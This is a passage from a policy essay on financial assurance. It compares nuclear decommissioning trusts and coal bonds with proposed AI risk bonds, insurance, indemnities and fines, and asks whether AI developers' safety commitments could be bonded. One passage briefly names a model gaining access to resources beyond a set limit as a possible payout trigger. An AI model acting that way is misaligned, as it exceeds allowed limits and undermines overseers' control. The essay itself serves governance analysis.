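Crowe's report for the inspector general noted that the NRC has never updated the minimum amounts set in 1986 dollars. The original studies, which Short and Toyooka date to the late 1970s and early 1980s, estimated the cost of dismantling one reference plant of each type. The formula doesn't distinguish between a clean reactor and one that has leaked radioactive water into the soil for years. It also assumes that operators pay to dispose of routine waste while the plant runs, so it leaves out the cost for operators who may have to store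 that waste until decommissioning.

Operators' recent estimates still differ widely from the formula. The estimate for Diablo Canyon's second reactor is $1.29 billion, while the formula gives about $570 million for a reactor of the same type and size in the same region. But the latest review can't show how often the formula is too high, because only four operators gave their own estimates and the rule doesn't let anyone use an estimate below the formula's minimum. Some estimates may also include work outside the NRC's definition of decommissioning.

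Spending at Oyster Creek, a closed plant in New Jersey, suggests that what the formula covers can matter more than its age. Holtec has spent $471 million on radiological work since taking over the plant in 2019 and expects to spend another $136 million. The $607 million total is slightly below the formula amount of $654 million. Storing used fuel and restoring the site bring the full cost to about $1.01 billion. The formula seems to have been about right for the work it covers, but an owner with only that amount would have run out of money. The comparison is rough because it mixes dollars from different years and leaves out the previous owner's spending.

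The NRC concedes that the formula doesn't give the actual cost of decommissioning a plant. It regards the minimum as a way to make sure operators have most of the money while the plant runs, and expects more accurate estimates later. About five years before shutdown, each operator must submit a preliminary estimate for its own site. After shutdown, it must compare its remaining money with its remaining costs every year and provide more financial assurance if the money falls short.

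This reply is reasonable for a plant that closes on schedule, since five years leaves some time to raise more money, but it is weaker for a plant that closes early. Costs also tend to exceed estimates. Crowe compared estimated and actual yearly costs in 62 reports from closed plants and found that spending exceeded the estimate in 49. Operators gave reasonable explanations, such as doing work sooner than planned, in 38 of those cases and none in the other 11.

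### A reactor that closed early

Exelon closed Three Mile Island's first reactor in September 2019 because it was losing money, although its license ran until 2034. (The second reactor has been shut since its accident in 1979.) Early closure ended the first reactor's revenue, brought forward the cost of looking after the plant, and gave the decommissioning trust less time to grow. Even without new deposits, a $600 million trust earning 2 percent above inflation would have grown to about $790 million in another 14 years.

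At the end of 2024 the trust held $633 million, and the remaining radiological work would cost $892 million. The trust was $259 million short of what it would have needed to pay for the work immediately. The NRC still accepted the funding because the owner planned to spread the work out until 2081. If the trust earned 2 percent a year and nothing was withdrawn, it would match the cost in about 17 years, but in practice some of the money goes toward guarding and maintaining the plant.

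Waiting also lets some of the radioactivity decay, which makes the work safer. But waiting only works if the trust grows faster than the cost of the work. If the return above inflation is 1 percent, the trust takes about 35 years to cover the cost. If wages and burial fees rise 2 percent a year faster than other prices, the trust never covers it, and the owner would have to add money decades after the plant stopped earning any. Since 1986, burial fees have outpaced other prices by much more than that.

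By 2025 the reactor's present owner, Constellation, was planning to restart it under a new name, as Crowe's report noted. Palisades also closed, in 2022, and returned to operating status in August 2025. A restart gives the trust more years to grow, but both plants had already drawn on their trusts. Holtec had spent $172 million on decommissioning and fuel storage at Palisades since taking it over.

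### Selling closed plants to specialists

Some utilities sell a closed plant rather than maintain it for half a century, typically to a company that specializes in dismantling reactors. The buyer takes over the license, the trust and the duty to finish decommissioning, and the NRC must approve the transfer. The seller gets rid of an open-ended liability, and the buyer hopes to do the job for less than the trust contains.

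Vermont Yankee closed at the end of 2014, and its owner, Entergy, planned to wait decades before dismantling it. In 2019 Entergy sold the plant to NorthStar, which began work at once and expects to finish by 2030. At the end of 2024 the plant's decommissioning trust held $114 million, and the remaining radiological work was expected to cost $72 million. A specialist like NorthStar can reuse its crews and equipment across sites, and starting early avoids decades of guarding an idle plant.

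The local community also gets its land back sooner, and the public no longer has to rely on fifty years of investment returns. However, the buyer may own little apart from closed plants and their trusts. If several of its projects run over budget, it may have no other money to draw on, whereas a large utility could pay from its other business. A fixed fund also gives the buyer a strong reason to save money, so inspectors have to make sure it doesn't do so by leaving contamination behind.

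Holtec's decommissioning projects are taking longer than it first planned. It now expects to release part of the Pilgrim site in Massachusetts in 2035 instead of 2027, and part of Indian Point in New York in 2041 instead of 2033. The trusts still appear large enough to pay for the remaining work. For Pilgrim, the NRC listed $485 million in the trust at the end of 2024 and $212 million of radiological work left to do.

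Those figures overstate the margin, because the NRC sized the funds for radiological cleanup alone but has let Holtec also use the Pilgrim and Oyster Creek trusts for used fuel and site restoration. At Oyster Creek, $281 million of the $777 million Holtec has spent went to managing used fuel. Owners expect to recover much of this cost from the federal government, which was supposed to take the fuel away and has not done so.

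### Britain and Germany

British Energy, which owned Britain's newer reactors, nearly collapsed in 2002 after electricity prices fell. The government rescued it and set up the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which took over paying for decommissioning in 2005. The company made fixed payments to the fund and owed it 65 percent of its spare cash flow. The fund later exchanged that claim for shares and sold them, most of them by the time the French company EDF completed its takeover of British Energy in 2009. The government promised to cover any shortfall in the fund.

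To keep that promise, the UK government put £5.1 billion into the fund in 2020–21 and expected to add £5.6 billion the next year. One reason was the rising cost of decommissioning. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the estimate had almost doubled in real terms since 2005, to £23.5 billion. The other reason was low returns. Keeping the fund separate from the operator protected the money if the operator went bankrupt, but most of it had sat in a government account that paid little interest.

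German utilities recorded their future nuclear costs as liabilities in their accounts and used the cash in their businesses. They did not have to keep a separate fund. This was close to self-bonding, and it looked safe while the utilities were among the strongest companies in Europe. But in 2011 the government decided to close all the country's reactors by 2022, and cheap renewable power cut the utilities' profits.

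In 2017 the German state took over storing and burying nuclear waste, while the utilities remained responsible for dismantling their reactors and packaging the waste. In return, the utilities paid €24.1 billion in cash into a state fund. This included a premium of about €6.2 billion, or 35 percent of the expected cost, which freed them from paying more if storage and burial became more expensive.

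Germany collected the money while the utilities could still pay, which Wyoming failed to do with its coal companies. But it also accepted the risk that a waste site would not be found on time. The legal target was to choose a site by 2031, but a 2024 study for the country's nuclear waste regulator suggested it might take until 2074. If the premium proves too small, taxpayers will pay the difference. The utilities still hold no separate fund for dismantling, so that work depends on their solvency.

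### Holding back profits until the work is done

*Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes an "environmental earnout", which would hold back part of an operator's profits until the land is repaired. Like a trust, it would collect money gradually, but the operator would receive the money as a reward for finishing the repair. The name comes from company takeovers, in which a buyer may hold back part of the price until the business meets agreed targets.

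The company in the earlier example could reclaim its 200-acre coal mine for about $2.55 million. If the mine made a profit of $1.5 million a year and the regulator held back 30 percent of it, the regulator would hold $4.5 million after ten years. The company would then have to spend $2.55 million on reclamation to get back $4.5 million, which is a much stronger incentive to reclaim the mine than saving the premium on a surety bond.

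If the mine failed after three years, the regulator would hold only $1.35 million. A company facing $2.55 million of work would save money by walking away, at least if creditors and regulators couldn't pursue it for the rest. The withheld profits wouldn't exceed the company's own cost until the sixth year, or the $3.96 million the regulator might need to pay a contractor until the ninth. A regulator could cover the early years by requiring a full bond at the start and reducing it as the withheld profits built up.

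An earnout also needs a definition of profit that the operator can't manipulate. A mining company could report no profit by selling its coal cheaply to a sister company. Even an honest operator may make no profit for years, as British Energy's troubles showed, and then the regulator collects nothing from the companies most likely to fail. Holding back a share of revenue would be harder to avoid, but it would take cash from a struggling company when it could least afford it. The same problem would arise with an AI developer that had large revenue but spent it all on computing power.

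Near the end, an operator might lack the cash to do the work that would release its profits. The regulator could return them in stages, as coal regulators do with reclamation bonds.

### Why the trusts held up better than coal self-bonds

The trusts already hold the assets, whereas a self-bond gave the regulator a claim on a company that had borrowed against the same mines. Paying in early also helped, because reactor owners collected money throughout the decades they sold electricity, while a coal company faced its largest reclamation bills as its revenue ran out.

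Regulated prices made those payments easy. A reactor like Vogtle's third produces about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, so a yearly payment of $8.7 million adds about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A state commission could let the operator add this to the bills of customers, who could not switch to a plant that paid nothing. A coal company that raised its prices to build up a reclamation fund would have lost sales to one that didn't.

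Customers can also make up a shortfall after a plant has closed. Peach Bottom 1, an early reactor in Pennsylvania that closed in 1974, had about $179 million in its trust at the end of 2024 and $259 million of work left. Its owner can cover the gap with a charge that electricity customers cannot avoid by switching suppliers, whereas the owner of a closed coal mine has no such customers to bill.

A decommissioning trust is a weak punishment for unsafe operation because much of its money came from electricity customers, and it pays for work the plant needs however well the company runs it. A careless operator may have to add money if it contaminates the site, but it doesn't forfeit the trust for breaking a safety rule. An AI safety bond could copy the trust's protection from creditors, but it would need separate rules for forfeiture. A frontier AI developer also has no captive customers to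 bill through a commission-approved charge, so its deposits would have to come from investors or from revenue it could otherwise spend on competing.

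## Financial guarantees proposed for AI developers

Reactor owners carry both accident insurance and a decommissioning trust. Most of the financial guarantees proposed for AI developers resemble the insurance, because they pay victims after a disaster. A performance bond instead pays when a developer breaks a promise, even if that harms nobody.

A government that wants AI developers to keep their safety promises and victims to be compensated would need both performance bonds and insurance. Suppose a developer promises to test a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test to beat a rival to market. If nobody misuses the model, insurance pays nothing, but the developer still forfeits its bond. If the developer instead runs every test it promised and a terrorist still uses the model in an attack, the insurance pays the victims and the developer keeps its bond.

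The proposals also differ in who pays first and who ends up with the loss:

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays first | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk bond | A harmful event that the developer has defined | Investors | Investors |
| AI catastrophe bond | A court award, a measured event or industry-wide losses | Investors | Investors |
| Compulsory insurance | Liability for a catastrophe | Insurers | Insurers, and victims above the liability cap |
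| Government indemnity | A catastrophe too large to insure | The government | Taxpayers, less the fees collected |
| Shared residual liability | Damages that one developer cannot pay | Its rivals | Its rivals |
| Fine backed by a surety bond | A proven breach of a rule | The surety | The developer, or the surety if the developer is insolvent |

### Investors who lose their money after a disaster

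Investors buy AI risk bonds by putting money, perhaps $100 million, into an escrow account for a few years. If a harmful event listed in the bond's terms occurs, some or all of the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with a return. The developer writes the list, on the theory that outsiders can't foresee how a model will misbehave. Independent auditors rate the developer's safety practices and its choice of events.

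The bond is supposed to reward safety through its yield. Investors who care only about their average return will buy it if

(1 − p)(1 + R) = 1 + r

where p is the yearly chance that they lose everything, R is the yield on the bond, and r is the return on a safe investment. If r is 4 percent and p is 2 percent, the developer must offer about 6.1 percent. Safeguards that cut p to 1 percent would lower the yield to about 5.1 percent and save the developer roughly $1 million a year. The proposal's own model assumes more cautious investors, who would want a higher yield but would accept less if the developer disclosed enough to reduce their uncertainty.

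The developer can also lower the yield by listing fewer events. A bond that pays after any incident causing at least $10 million of harm might have a p of 2 percent, while one that pays only above $10 billion might have a p of 0.1 percent and need a yield of 4.1 percent. The developer would save $2 million a year, but the victims of a $1 billion disaster would get nothing.

Investors lose money only when victims get paid, so they should prefer the narrowest list, though supporters expect them to demand higher yields when the list is too narrow. Auditors could give a narrow list a poor rating, but investors would have little reason to care. A regulator could set the list instead, although the proposal aims to avoid that.

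The developer also doesn't have to repay the investors, whereas it would have to repay a surety. After selling the bond, it has less reason to be careful until it needs to sell another.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar instrument, modeled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Each developer's yearly payment to investors would depend partly on its score on an independent safety index.

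The article compares three triggers for payment. A court award is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources beyond a set limit, allows faster payment but may not correspond to a real catastrophe. The third trigger is total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments over whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Triggers can also be combined; for example, a technical failure could move the money into escrow, and a court ruling could then release it.

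AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because AI risks are uncertain, it also assumes they would want an extra return of four to six times that amount, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the covered sum each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

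A developer paying $10 million a year for a bond would get $70 million to $100 million of cover, but the average payout would be only $1.4 million to $2 million a year. A company with billions in revenue could set aside $100 million itself for less, so it would probably buy the bond only if the law required it.

The 2 percent figure is also not based on any record of AI catastrophes. The article suggests that a lack of buyers for the bonds would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also decline to buy because they didn't understand the triggers, or because they already owned AI shares, which would probably fall after the same disaster.

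### Insurance on the nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences," which are events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims could sue only the developer, but would not have to prove that it was careless. The law would cap the developer's liability and require every frontier developer to insure against it. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care.

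The model for an insured liability cap is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits American reactor owners' liability to the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). A cap leaves some victims unpaid in a very large disaster. But a bankrupt developer would leave them unpaid too, so a high cap with insurance may get them more money than unlimited liability without insurance.

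Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because of a "winner's curse," in which the developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay for the risk anyway. Insurers may also improve safety directly. They would probably have to pool their money to cover such large losses, and insurers in a pool can fund safety research together without worrying that a competitor will benefit from it.

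Nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect plants. The industry also has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one mutual insurer requires its members to join. After one utility ignored safety warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the firing of the chief executive.

It is less clear that insurers could do the same for AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, argues that liability insurers probably can't model the largest AI risks accurately or get developers to take meaningful precautions. Trout expects insurers to study how disasters might happen, as nuclear insurers do when there are too few past accidents to estimate the risk from. This is much harder for an AI model than for a reactor, where an engineer can trace how a failed pump might lead to a meltdown. *Catastrophic Liability*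 favors the nuclear comparison but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear compared with those of a nuclear one.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and developers could also disagree about whether a claim qualifies. If a criminal carries out an attack using textbooks, a chemist's help and advice from a model, the insurer and developer may dispute whether it was an "AI incident."

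Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the draft report's suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. If victims can't sue a developer, its insurer has no claims to pay and little reason to check its safeguards. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would weaken insurance in this way by exempting developers of frontier models from some liability. It would not necessarily weaken a performance bond, because the developer would owe the bond money for breaking its promise rather than for injuring someone.

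### A government indemnity priced by experts

Some disasters would be too large for any pool of insurers to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the damage from these disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fair fee would be the expected loss of $100 million.

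The government set nuclear operators' fees for a similar promise by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. An operator could therefore lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout wants the fee to reflect the actual risk and would estimate that risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. The method gives higher rewards to answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of the experts choose "1 in 10,000" and the group had predicted 15 percent, that answer earns a reward. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so answering honestly usually gives them the best chance of a reward.

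Developers would still want to report a low risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add the most to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. A project would get $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if a single developer gave $4 million.

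Experts might answer the survey honestly and still be badly wrong. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, they could overestimate or underestimate that chance for decades without finding out. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group expected, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. Unless the government adjusted the fee for each developer's safeguards, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing power. The old nuclear fees had the same flaw.

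Trout concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. The indemnity would be worthless as compensation for such a catastrophe, and the fee would work as a tax on dangerous training runs. The tax could still make developers more careful, but only if improving their safeguards lowered it.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes requiring developers to cover each other's unpaid damages. If one developer caused $125 billion of damage, about as much as Hurricane Katrina, and could pay only $50 billion, its rivals would owe the other $75 billion, in shares based on how risky each of them was. Three rivals with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent would pay $37.5 billion, $22.5 billion and $15 billion. The $500 million of catastrophe bonds that the industry could support at first, according to AI Frontiers,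 would cover 0.4 percent of the damage.

American states use a similar system to protect customers of failed insurance companies. Friedman expects developers that share losses to monitor each other, exchange safety tools and agree on common precautions, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. They might also set up a mutual insurer that offers better terms to members with stronger safeguards.

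A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay for part of a disaster. The simplest remedy is to make the developer pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. But Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a developer that was close to an important safety breakthrough. The rivals could instead start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan to the developer.

It would also be hard to give the rivals enough control over each other. A developer can't inspect a competitor's unreleased models or order it to run a test, and the competitor has commercial reasons to refuse access. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. As in a bond pool with few members, the same disaster could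 also leave the rivals short of money.

### Fines with money behind them

A legislature could also fine developers for breaking safety rules and require them to guarantee payment in advance, by buying insurance or posting a bond. This is the closest of these arrangements to a performance bond, because the government would have to prove a breach but not harm.

A surety bond or a cash deposit would deter an AI developer more than insurance would, because if an insurer pays the fine, the developer loses only any later increase in its premiums.

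Guaranteeing payment helps only if the developer might otherwise be unable to pay. Even the smallest developer that has to follow a framework under California's SB 53 takes in more than $1 million a day, enough to cover the maximum fine for a violation. A bond guaranteeing that fine would add almost nothing unless the legislature also made the fine much larger.

### The law in late 2026

At least one draft law would have let a regulator demand insurance. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote its *Model Legislation* (2024) for Congress to draw on. The draft would have required developers of the most capable AI systems to get separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model weights and the release.

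According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger thezvi, the draft would have let the permitting agency make insurance a condition of a permit. The agency would also have considered each applicant's plan for getting liability insurance or reducing the risk in other ways. Developers would have faced strict liability, so insurers would have had claims to cover. This insurance would have covered harm, but it would not have made a developer forfeit money just for breaking a promise.

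California relies on fines, as do New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Representative Jay Obernolte's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Measure | Maximum civil penalty for breaking safety duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
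| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation for each day it continues |

All three measures can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, even if nobody is hurt. Like a performance bond, they apply when a party fails to meet its commitments, but the government has to collect the money after the violation.

None of the New York text, the federal bill, or the section of California's law that makes developers follow their frameworks requires a bond, insurance or other proof that a developer could pay for a disaster. Congress alone had dozens of AI bills before it in September 2026, so some other measure might require such proof.

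If a court treated a skipped test as a violation that continued until the developer ran it, the federal bill's daily penalties could reach $30 million after a month. A developer that ignored an emergency order to withdraw a model could owe $300 million after a month, and people who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also require yearly outside audits of whether large developers follow their frameworks, which should make breaches easier to prove. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The organization would vet developers somewhat as a surety vets contractors, but with less at stake. It could lose its license for poor work, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

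New York's law and the federal bill both forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model unless it files a statement about its ownership and pays toward the regulator's costs. Lawmakers could require a bond with the same filing, much as a coal operator must post one before it gets a permit.

They would need stronger penalties for leaving it out, however. Operating without the statement costs $1,000 a day in New York and would cost $10,000 a day under the federal bill. At those rates, a year without a bond would cost a developer $365,000 or $3.65 million, which may be less than the premium.

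The federal bill, if passed, could also make it harder for a state to require a bond first. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The bill does not mention bonds, so a state could argue it was still free to require them. But a developer would have a good argument against a state bond that secured its promise to publish test results or admit auditors.

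## Which AI safety commitments can be bonded

A legislature that wanted AI developers to post bonds would first have to choose which promises the bonds would secure. Some commitments in safety frameworks resemble a contractor's promise to finish a library, but others have almost nothing in common with it.

### What the older bonds relied on

Construction and mining bonds worked best under six conditions: the principal had promised a specified task, someone could estimate the cost of finishing it, a default was easy to see, another company could do the work, the obligation had a definite end, and failures mostly happened one at a time.

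Bonds became unreliable or hard to get when a condition was missing, as with design-build contracts, water treatment with no end date, and the coal bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016.

### Repair duties and liability for harm

A mine operator has to pay for reclamation however careful it is, but for pollution only if it causes some.

An AI safety commitment often involves both kinds of cost. Suppose a developer promises a security upgrade that costs $20 million. That expense resembles the cost of a repair duty, because the developer has to spend the money in any case and an engineer can check the estimate. If skipping the upgrade raises the yearly chance of someone stealing the model from 1 to 3 percent, and a theft would do $5 billion of harm, then skipping it adds $100 million a year to the expected harm. But nobody has good data for those percentages, and even without the upgrade there would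 be no theft in 97 years out of 100.

A completion bond would cover the $20 million, and liability insurance would have to cover the $5 billion.

Some commitments, such as a promise to pause, require no work. A developer that pauses gives up revenue and its lead over its rivals.

### Four commitments compared

The table applies the six conditions to four promises of the kind developers make in their frameworks.

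| Condition | Report by a set date | Outside evaluation | Security level before deployment | Pause at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified task | Yes, except for quality | If the terms of access are written down | If the promise names a standard | Rarely |
| Cost can be estimated | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Hardly, since it is mostly lost business |
| Visible default | Yes | Yes, at least to the evaluator | Only to an inspector | Often disputed |
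| Someone else can do it | Partly | Other evaluators can, if the developer admits them | Security firms can, before release | No |
| Definite end | Yes | Yes | No, the defenses need upkeep | Only if the promise sets a length |
| Failures come separately | Mostly | Mostly | No, developers may share a software flaw | No, rivals react to each other |

Reports and evaluations come closest to construction work, because someone else can complete them if the developer doesn't. Security is similar until the developer releases the model. No one else can carry out a pause on the developer's behalf at any stage.

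### Publishing a report on time

In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report has to describe the company's tests and safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. If no new report had appeared by the end of February 2027, anyone could tell from the publication dates that Anthropic had defaulted.

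A risk report can be published on time and still be inadequate. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the February report's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A bond tied to the publication date would still not have been forfeited. Tying the bond to quality would require someone to judge whether an argument was good enough, which is much harder than checking whether a window leaks.

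Even a deadline can be difficult to bond. Anthropic (2026) lists some lapses under the first version of its policy, including a round of model evaluations finished three days after a three-month interval ended. The company said the extra days had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Forfeiting a large bond for a three-day delay would have been harsh, and the threat of forfeiture might have led to worse tests. A charge for each day of delay, which is common in building contracts, would suit such a commitment better.

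If a developer refused to write its report, an outside evaluator could write one, but only with access to the developer's models and internal data.

### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted." Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to its board, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in the company. These steps are easy to verify, and a reviewer would know if the company skipped one.

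It is harder to tell when the duty applies. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies judge how serious the redactions are. A bonded promise would work better if it required a review of every report, so that nobody had to argue about whether the duty applied.

The terms of access matter as much as the access itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, but did neither. The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying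 it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to tell readers about these redactions.

Both cases count as allowing an outside evaluation, but readers learned very different amounts from them. A bond would have to secure written terms on what the evaluator can see, what it can publish, and who settles disputes over redactions.

The evaluator's verdict should not affect the bond. If a bad review cost the developer millions, the developer would look for lenient reviewers, and an honest reviewer might soften its criticism. METR's February review was unfavorable, but the developer still kept its promise.

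A bond might be most useful for protecting outside evaluators' long-term access to a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. A developer could be tempted to end that access just as the evaluators found something embarrassing. If the access were bonded, ending it would cost the developer money, and the breach would be obvious immediately.

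### Reaching a security level before deployment

Security work is much like construction: a standard can list the required controls, a contractor can price them, and an inspector can hire people to try to break in. If the developer ran out of money halfway through, another firm could finish the job. A surety might take on this work if the developer let outsiders into its most sensitive systems.

Most frameworks give the developer more discretion than a building specification would. Google DeepMind's, one of twelve that METR compares, recommends security levels for dangerous models but also lets the company proceed if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate." Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of five levels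 defined by RAND, a research institute, but it does not promise to do so alone.

A developer can also change what a level means while keeping its name. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual skill and access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that they had little effect on the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be correct, but a bond on "ASL-3 security" would have secured less after the change. A bond would need to name the attackers that the defenses must withstand.

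A secure system, unlike a finished bridge, needs constant upkeep because attackers improve. A surety would probably guarantee only that the developer passed an inspection on a certain date. If the developer released the model before finishing the security work and someone stole it, finishing the work later would not get the model back.

### Pausing when a model becomes too dangerous

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

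That clause was tested in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. Within two weeks it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

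It would be hard to decide whether OpenAI should have forfeited a bond. OpenAI paused the largest planned run, but that isn't necessarily the same as halting further development of Astra. A regulator would have to prove that OpenAI kept developing Astra before it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would hold most of the evidence, and it was also responsible for deciding what "adequate" meant.

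A numerical threshold can be just as hard to apply. One condition of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is that AI capabilities are improving at twice the pace they would without much help from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and without seeing the private report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

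On November 9, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the policy covers expected progress as well as what a single model can do. But a court deciding whether to order a bond forfeited would have to choose a date and a definition. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also smaller than the likely error in the estimate.

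Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause, but it chose to slow down anyway. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on November 30 the company announced it had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. So a developer may pause without a bond, at least when public and political pressure is strong. But Anthropic chose the length of this pause and can end it at any time.

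Pauses also tend to fail together. If one developer breaks its promise to pause and pulls ahead, its rivals have a stronger reason to break theirs. A surety that had guaranteed all these promises could face several claims in a month.

### Would Anthropic have forfeited a bond in 2026?

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

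On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its new safety roadmap contains public goals that "are not hard commitments."

The current version still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model but can't yet show that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The second is when all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained those risks and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

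Suppose a regulator had held a bond on the 2025 policy. The result would have depended on how the bond was worded.

If a bond had secured Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "as amended from time to time," the company would have lost nothing by changing the policy. Since at least October 2024, its board had been able to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes the clause that allows this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

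If the bond secured the 2025 text for a fixed term, the rewrite alone would probably not have been a breach either. To breach that text, Anthropic would have had to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automated research, though it admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had.

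The fixed text would have mattered more in November. The 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research, with its own required safeguards. Once Anthropic announced that it had met the similar threshold in its new policy, a regulator holding Anthropic to the old promise could have asked it to show that it had those safeguards or had stopped training. Anthropic would have had to respond, and it might have had a good answer, since the two thresholds differ and its announcement relied partly on future models.

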